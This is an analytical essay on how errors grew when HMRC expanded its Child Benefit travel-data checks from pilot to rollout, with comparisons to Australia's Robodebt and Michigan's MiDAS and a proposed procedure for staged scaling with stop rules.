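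That still leaves 300 people who were wrongly refused and did not appeal. The organisation can reach more of them by putting the specific reason in the denial notice, accepting appeals by phone, or automatically sending doubtful denials to a second reviewer. It should expect more appeals as a result and staff for them. If the share of 10,000 denials that were appealed rose from 10% to 40%, and each appeal took an hour, the work would grow from 1,000 hours to 4,000.

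A hearing afterwards may be enough when a flag does little harm, but if the harm is severe or irreversible, as with an eviction or a cancelled operation, the decision should wait until the person has had a chance to answer. An organisation can then make only as many of these decisions as it can hold hearings for. A missile strike allows no hearing, so the only substitutes are independent evidence before the strike and, after an error, a search of the remaining target list for entries with the same fault.

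## Moving from a pilot to full volume

Organisations usually try a new system on a few thousand cases first and use the pilot's error rate to forecast the full programme's. The forecast holds only if the full programme examines the same kinds of case, applies the same checks and has equally skilled staff. Growth makes all three conditions harder to maintain. A small team of specialists can't do ten times the work, so managers bring in new people and then simplify the checks they find hard. If the kinds of case change at the same time, it becomes very difficult to tell which change caused the extra errors.

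This happened to HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, in 2025, when it searched travel records for parents who had moved abroad but were still receiving Child Benefit. The scheme matched data without AI, and HMRC says its staff made every decision to suspend a payment. The fullest account is *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) by the National Audit Office, which audits British public spending.

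### The Child Benefit pilot

Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families. A parent who claims for a newborn may have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16, so payments can continue for years after a family emigrates.

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, holds passenger details that airlines send it before each flight. HMRC gave it the names of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants, and it returned 4,262 who seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. The passenger data was known to include people who booked a flight and never boarded. The pilot also used no ferry or train records, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry appeared to have stayed abroad. The Home Office advised HMRC not to judge residence on this evidence alone.

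HMRC therefore checked the matches before acting on them. It dropped 79 for reasons such as the claimant's death. Experienced investigators then looked for the others in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages, and dropped 527 who were evidently still working in Britain. HMRC immediately suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. If they did not reply, it ended their claims.

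HMRC found that 2,245 of the 3,656 families were ineligible, a PPV of 61%, compared with 50% for its other Child Benefit inquiries. The pilot ran from March to December 2024. HMRC estimated that it had prevented £15 million in wrong payments, and that a larger scheme would save £14 for every £1 spent. But even this successful pilot stopped payments to 1,411 families who were entitled to them.

### What changed in the rollout

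| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiries opened | 3,656 in ten months | 23,794 in three months |
| Period searched for absences | 12 months | 5 years |
| Check for UK employment | Before suspension | After suspension |
| Staff | Experienced investigators | Temporary staff |
| Questions for people who had travelled to Europe | 14 | 73 |

HMRC had planned to use investigators from another benefit, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. Reading PAYE records takes judgement. A company director's salary, for instance, is weak evidence that the director lives in Britain. At a workshop in May 2025, operations and policy staff decided that the PAYE check was too hard for newcomers and moved it to the end of each inquiry, after HMRC had stopped the payments. They also approved the longer form, which HMRC never tested.

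The search of travel records grew from one year to five without anyone at HMRC deciding that it should. Staff discovered this only after the rollout had begun, because the Home Office was still matching about the same share of claimants, which hid the change in who was flagged. The longer search covered more trips per family, so there were more chances for a return record to be missing, and it picked up some absences from before the child in question was born.

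No single official was responsible for the scheme, and nobody formally assessed the risks of these changes. In June 2025 HMRC asked the cross-government board that oversees such data sharing to approve the rollout based on the pilot. HMRC did not mention what the workshop had agreed a month earlier, and the rules did not clearly require it to. The board therefore approved a different process from the one it had seen evidence about.

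HMRC opened 200 to 450 inquiries a week until mid-September. It then opened 1,438 in one week and, by late October, 5,240 in one week, more than in the whole pilot. When it began to speed up, it had closed only about 240 of the first 2,000 inquiries, so it had little evidence of how many were mistaken.

Many of the people recorded as having moved abroad had not. *The Detail*, a Northern Irish investigative news site, described a woman who missed her flight because she was in intensive care with sepsis. In its article *'Deeply troubling'*, a single mother in Yorkshire with no passport recalled being told by letter that she had moved to Spain. She thought it was a scam and ignored it until her payments stopped. Families in Northern Ireland had flown out of Belfast and come home through Dublin and over the land border, where nobody records travellers.

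HMRC learned of the problem in mid-October, as calls from claimants rose, and stopped opening inquiries at the end of the month. It trained the new staff to do a simpler PAYE check, which restored 5,327 payments by mid-November, and let other claimants confirm by telephone that they lived in the UK.

### Why the published figures differ

According to the National Audit Office, the share of investigated matches that HMRC confirmed as ineligible fell from 54% in the pilot to 38% in the rollout. Ministers, officials and newspapers have used several other figures for the same scheme.

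| Published figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 61% ineligible | Pilot, as a share of the 3,656 inquiries |
| 54% ineligible | Pilot, as a share of 4,183 matches, including the 527 that the PAYE check removed |
| 63% eligible | Rollout, HMRC's count for 30 November 2025 |
| 71% eligible | Rollout, HMRC's count for 31 December 2025 |
| 38% ineligible | Rollout, as of April 2026 |
| 39% ineligible | Rollout, as of July 2026 |

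The two pilot figures have the same numerator, 2,245 people, but different denominators. The auditors used the larger denominator because the rollout's total also includes people cleared by a PAYE check, although in the rollout HMRC had suspended these people's payments before the check cleared them.

The 63% and 71% measure the opposite outcome, the share of claimants who were eligible, and both were wrong. A minister's written answer to Parliament, *Child Benefit* (Tomlinson, 2025), gave 14,994 eligible claimants, 1,019 ineligible ones and 7,781 open cases. In January, HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, told MPs that the number of eligible claimants had risen to 17,048, according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). But in a September letter to the committee, Marks (2026) put the nearly final total at about 14,400 and revised the December figure down to 12,800. HMRC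 had mistakenly counted some matches that it had assessed without opening an inquiry, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of an earlier letter, *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026).

The early count of ineligible people was misleading in the same direction. Newspapers reported that only 4.3% of the families had been claiming wrongly. The count started low because eligible families reply quickly to get their money back, while HMRC has to wait before it can treat a missing reply as a sign that a family is ineligible. In the revised figures, 8% of closed cases were ineligible at the end of December, which would have made the scheme look almost useless. The share was 41% at the end of February and 39% in July, after some people had successfully challenged the decision.

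HMRC also gave a higher figure for the pilot in November 2025, when it told the committee that nearly three-quarters of the pilot's inquiries had found non-compliance, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025). This higher figure may reflect an earlier count. Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* reports that the pilot removed 2,600 people, which would be 71% of the inquiries.

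### What explains the fall

HMRC could have predicted part of the fall in PPV before the rollout. Without the PAYE check, it would have suspended another 527 people who were working in Britain during the pilot, and PPV would have been 54% instead of 61%. PPV in the rollout was 39%, so something else accounts for the remaining 15 percentage points of the fall.

HMRC's explanation is that it let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. The National Audit Office agrees that this probably made the checks easier to pass, so some people who live abroad may have kept their benefit by saying they didn't. HMRC also gave claimants the benefit of the doubt in the simpler PAYE check, which cleared 22% of matches, compared with 13% in the pilot.

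The same facts could also mean that the pilot's figure was too high. HMRC counted people as ineligible if they never replied, so an eligible mother who threw the letter away could have counted as a success. The rollout's figure has the same weakness. The number of ineligible claimants jumped from 1,000 to 9,600 in January and February, and Marks had told MPs that people who did not respond were "deemed to have left the country". Nobody has published how many of them had actually left. HMRC could estimate this by taking a random sample of people who never replied and asking schools whether their children still attended.

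The five-year search probably added false flags too, but no published figures isolate its effect. The best-known fault, in Northern Ireland, explains very little of the overall fall in PPV. Only 82 of the 826 people there who received an inquiry were ineligible, a PPV of 10%. Excluding all 826 would raise the rollout's PPV from 39% to 40%.

Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, suggested to the Treasury Committee that the pilot had too few Northern Irish cases, perhaps 140, to reveal the problem. But 140 cases are enough to reveal a difference this large. About 76 of them would have been ineligible at the pilot's overall rate of 54%, compared with 14 at a rate of 10%. If the fault was as common in the pilot as in the rollout, HMRC missed it because it did not look at the region separately.

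The two stages are hard to compare because HMRC changed the cases, the checks and the standard of proof at the same time. The rollout opened 6.5 times as many inquiries as the pilot. It produced about four times as many correct suspensions and about ten times as many wrongful ones, in which families lost payments they were entitled to.

### Savings and avoidable harm

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, compared with the £128 million it had expected in the first year. The average saving per ineligible claimant, about £6,300, was close to the plan. Savings fell short because HMRC found about 9,500 ineligible claimants instead of the expected 20,475.

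The £60 million is roughly £4,200 for each family whose payments HMRC wrongly suspended. HMRC later paid these families what it owed them, and most would probably put the harm of the delay well below £4,200, so the scheme may have done more good than harm. But HMRC could have made most of the savings with far less harm. Keeping the PAYE check would have spared about 5,300 families. Assuming each check took ten minutes, four trained people could have checked all 40,537 of the rollout's original matches in a year, and HMRC had funding for 180 new staff.

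Warning families before suspending their payments would also have been cheap. A family with two children receives about £45 a week, so an extra month of payments to 9,300 ineligible families would have cost about £1.8 million, or 3% of the savings. Eligible families could have used that month to reply.

HMRC had few measures of how the scheme affected claimants. It could not tell the auditors the average time it took to restore a payment. By April 2026 it had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. HMRC cites the low compensation total and number of complaints as reassuring, but eligible people often don't complain or claim compensation, just as few patients appeal when they are denied treatment.

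### The 2026 restart

HMRC resumed opening inquiries in March 2026. It now checks PAYE records first and gives people at least a month to respond before it suspends anything. Those who miss that deadline have another month before HMRC decides. The travel data include ferries and trains, and HMRC excludes children born after the supposed absence and people in Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland. Claimants need two kinds of evidence instead of four and can send it online.

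It also limited new inquiries to 50 a week, and to 100 a week from the second half of April. A separate team checked how every case was handled, and staff phoned claimants to find out whether they had understood the letters.

Marks reported that HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new inquiries by 27 July, well above the roughly 1,800 it would have opened at 100 a week. It had closed about 650 cases and found almost half of those claimants ineligible. PPV in the first rollout was 51%, excluding the 5,327 people whom the late PAYE check cleared and whom HMRC would now remove at the start. The new process has therefore not yet proved more accurate on the cases that remain after that check, although its PPV may rise as HMRC closes the cases of people who never reply. The improvement Marks claims is over 39%, a figure that includes the 5,327. The clearest gain so far is that a family flagged by mistake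 now usually has to fill in a form rather than lose its income.

### Robodebt and MiDAS

Two earlier schemes removed more of the human checking and ran for much longer. Both applied fixed rules to matched data and did not use machine learning.

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, compared the fortnightly income that people on benefits reported with the annual pay that employers reported to the tax office. Before 2016, its staff investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year and could ask employers for payslips. Under the automated system, which the public called Robodebt, the government expected about 783,000 in 2016–17, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017). Recipients now had to explain each discrepancy themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they did not, the software spread their annual pay evenly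 across 26 fortnights.

This averaging created debts for people who had reported their income correctly. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job and truthfully reports no income while she is on benefits. The software averages her earnings over the whole year, to A$1,000 a fortnight, and flags that amount as undeclared income for each fortnight she spent on benefits.

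The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, more than three years after the national launch, when it conceded a court case. In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. A slower launch would not have fixed that defect, but comparing a few hundred debts with payslips would have exposed it before hundreds of thousands of people received a demand.

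Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS in October 2013. The software searched claims up to six years old for discrepancies and sent people questionnaires, often through online accounts they no longer used. If they did not reply within ten days, it could issue a fraud finding, with a penalty of four times the disputed sum plus interest. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread people's earnings evenly over periods that included weeks they had not worked. Fraud findings rose about fivefold, according to Robert Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018).

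The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in August 2015, after claimants sued. Two years later, it completed its own review of 62,784 findings.

| Who made the finding | Number | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Staff may have handled different kinds of case, so the gap does not measure how many errors they prevented. About 70% of all the findings were wrong. If the agency's fraud findings before MiDAS had all been correct, and the number of findings then rose fivefold with 70% of the new total wrong, only about one in eight of the *added* findings would have been correct.

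| | Child Benefit | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in volume | 6.5 times the pilot | About 39 times, as forecast | About 5 times as many fraud findings |
| Check removed or delayed | Employment check before suspension | Staff inquiries to employers | Staff decision in most fraud cases |
| How the agency treated silence | The claimant has left the UK | The averaged income is correct | The claimant committed fraud |
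| Time from launch to halt | 3 months | Over 3 years | 22 months |

HMRC corrected its mistake much sooner than Michigan did, probably because parents notice within weeks when a regular payment stops. Many people in Michigan learned of a fraud finding only when the state seized their tax refund or wages, sometimes years after they had last claimed benefits.

All three agencies treated a failure to respond as an answer, which makes a system look accurate to the people who run it. A manager who increased MiDAS's volume in careful steps but counted each unanswered questionnaire as confirmed fraud would have found no reason to stop. Staged growth is therefore useful only if managers measure error in a way that doesn't depend on the system's own rules.

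### A procedure for scaling up

Before expanding, an organisation should write down what it piloted: the data and search period, the checks and their order, the letters, how staff were trained, and what happens when someone does not reply. It should then keep these fixed while the volume grows. If something has to change, staff can test that change alone, at the pilot's volume, on a randomly chosen half of the cases. If trained staff are not available, the rollout should wait for them, since review capacity limits how fast it can safely grow.

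The size of each step should depend on how long results take to arrive. Under HMRC's new process, a disputed case can take about nine weeks to reach a decision. At 50 inquiries a week, about 450 people would enter the process before the first results were complete. At the October 2025 peak of 5,240 a week, about 47,000 would.

HMRC could have opened its 23,800 inquiries in batches of 400, 1,600, 6,400 and 15,400, three months apart. People who had left the country would have continued to receive money while they waited for their batch. At £45 a week and the rollout's PPV of 39%, this delay would have cost about £14 million, nearly a quarter of the estimated savings. An organisation that finds this too expensive can take larger steps, but it should compare the cost of delay with the harm of repeating an undetected mistake thousands of times.

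After each batch, staff should calculate PPV for the added cases alone, because the average over all cases can hide a bad batch. They should do the same for each region and type of case, which would have exposed the problem in Northern Ireland. They need to wait until nearly all the cases have closed before calculating these figures, because the early results from the Child Benefit rollout were misleading. They also need to investigate a random sample of people who did not reply.

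Before they see any results, managers should decide what result would stop the expansion, because at that point they have less reason to explain a bad one away. Such a rule needs few cases. Suppose HMRC had decided to pause if fewer than 50 of the first 100 completed inquiries found an ineligible claimant. If 61% of inquiries had still found one, as in the pilot, the rule would have caused a needless pause about 1% of the time. At the actual rate of 39%, it would have failed to stop the rollout less than 2% of the time.

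PPV is known late, so an organisation also needs a faster warning. In most weeks of August and September 2025, HMRC handled calls equal to 4% to 10% of its open inquiries, but the figure reached 13% in the week of 29 September. A rule to pause at 12%, a level chosen here with hindsight, would have prevented more than 14,000 later inquiries. Total complaints about Child Benefit inquiries did not rise, presumably because they covered many other cases, so the warning has to come from the people the new system flags.

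Finally, one named person should have to approve any change to the process, and whoever authorised the rollout should hear about it before it takes effect. Stopping should be easier than changing the process, so a team leader who sees something wrong should be able to pause new cases without a meeting, while dropping a check should require evidence and a signature. After any substantial change, the volume should return to the size of the first batch.

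HMRC will soon have a chance to apply this rule. Marks expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million forecast for its first five years, and HMRC is considering searching a longer period to make up some of the shortfall. It plans to exclude absences from before the claim began and to avoid investigating anyone twice over the same absence. Those safeguards address known faults, but a longer search would still bring in people the current process has not tested, so HMRC should start again at 50 or 100 inquiries a week.
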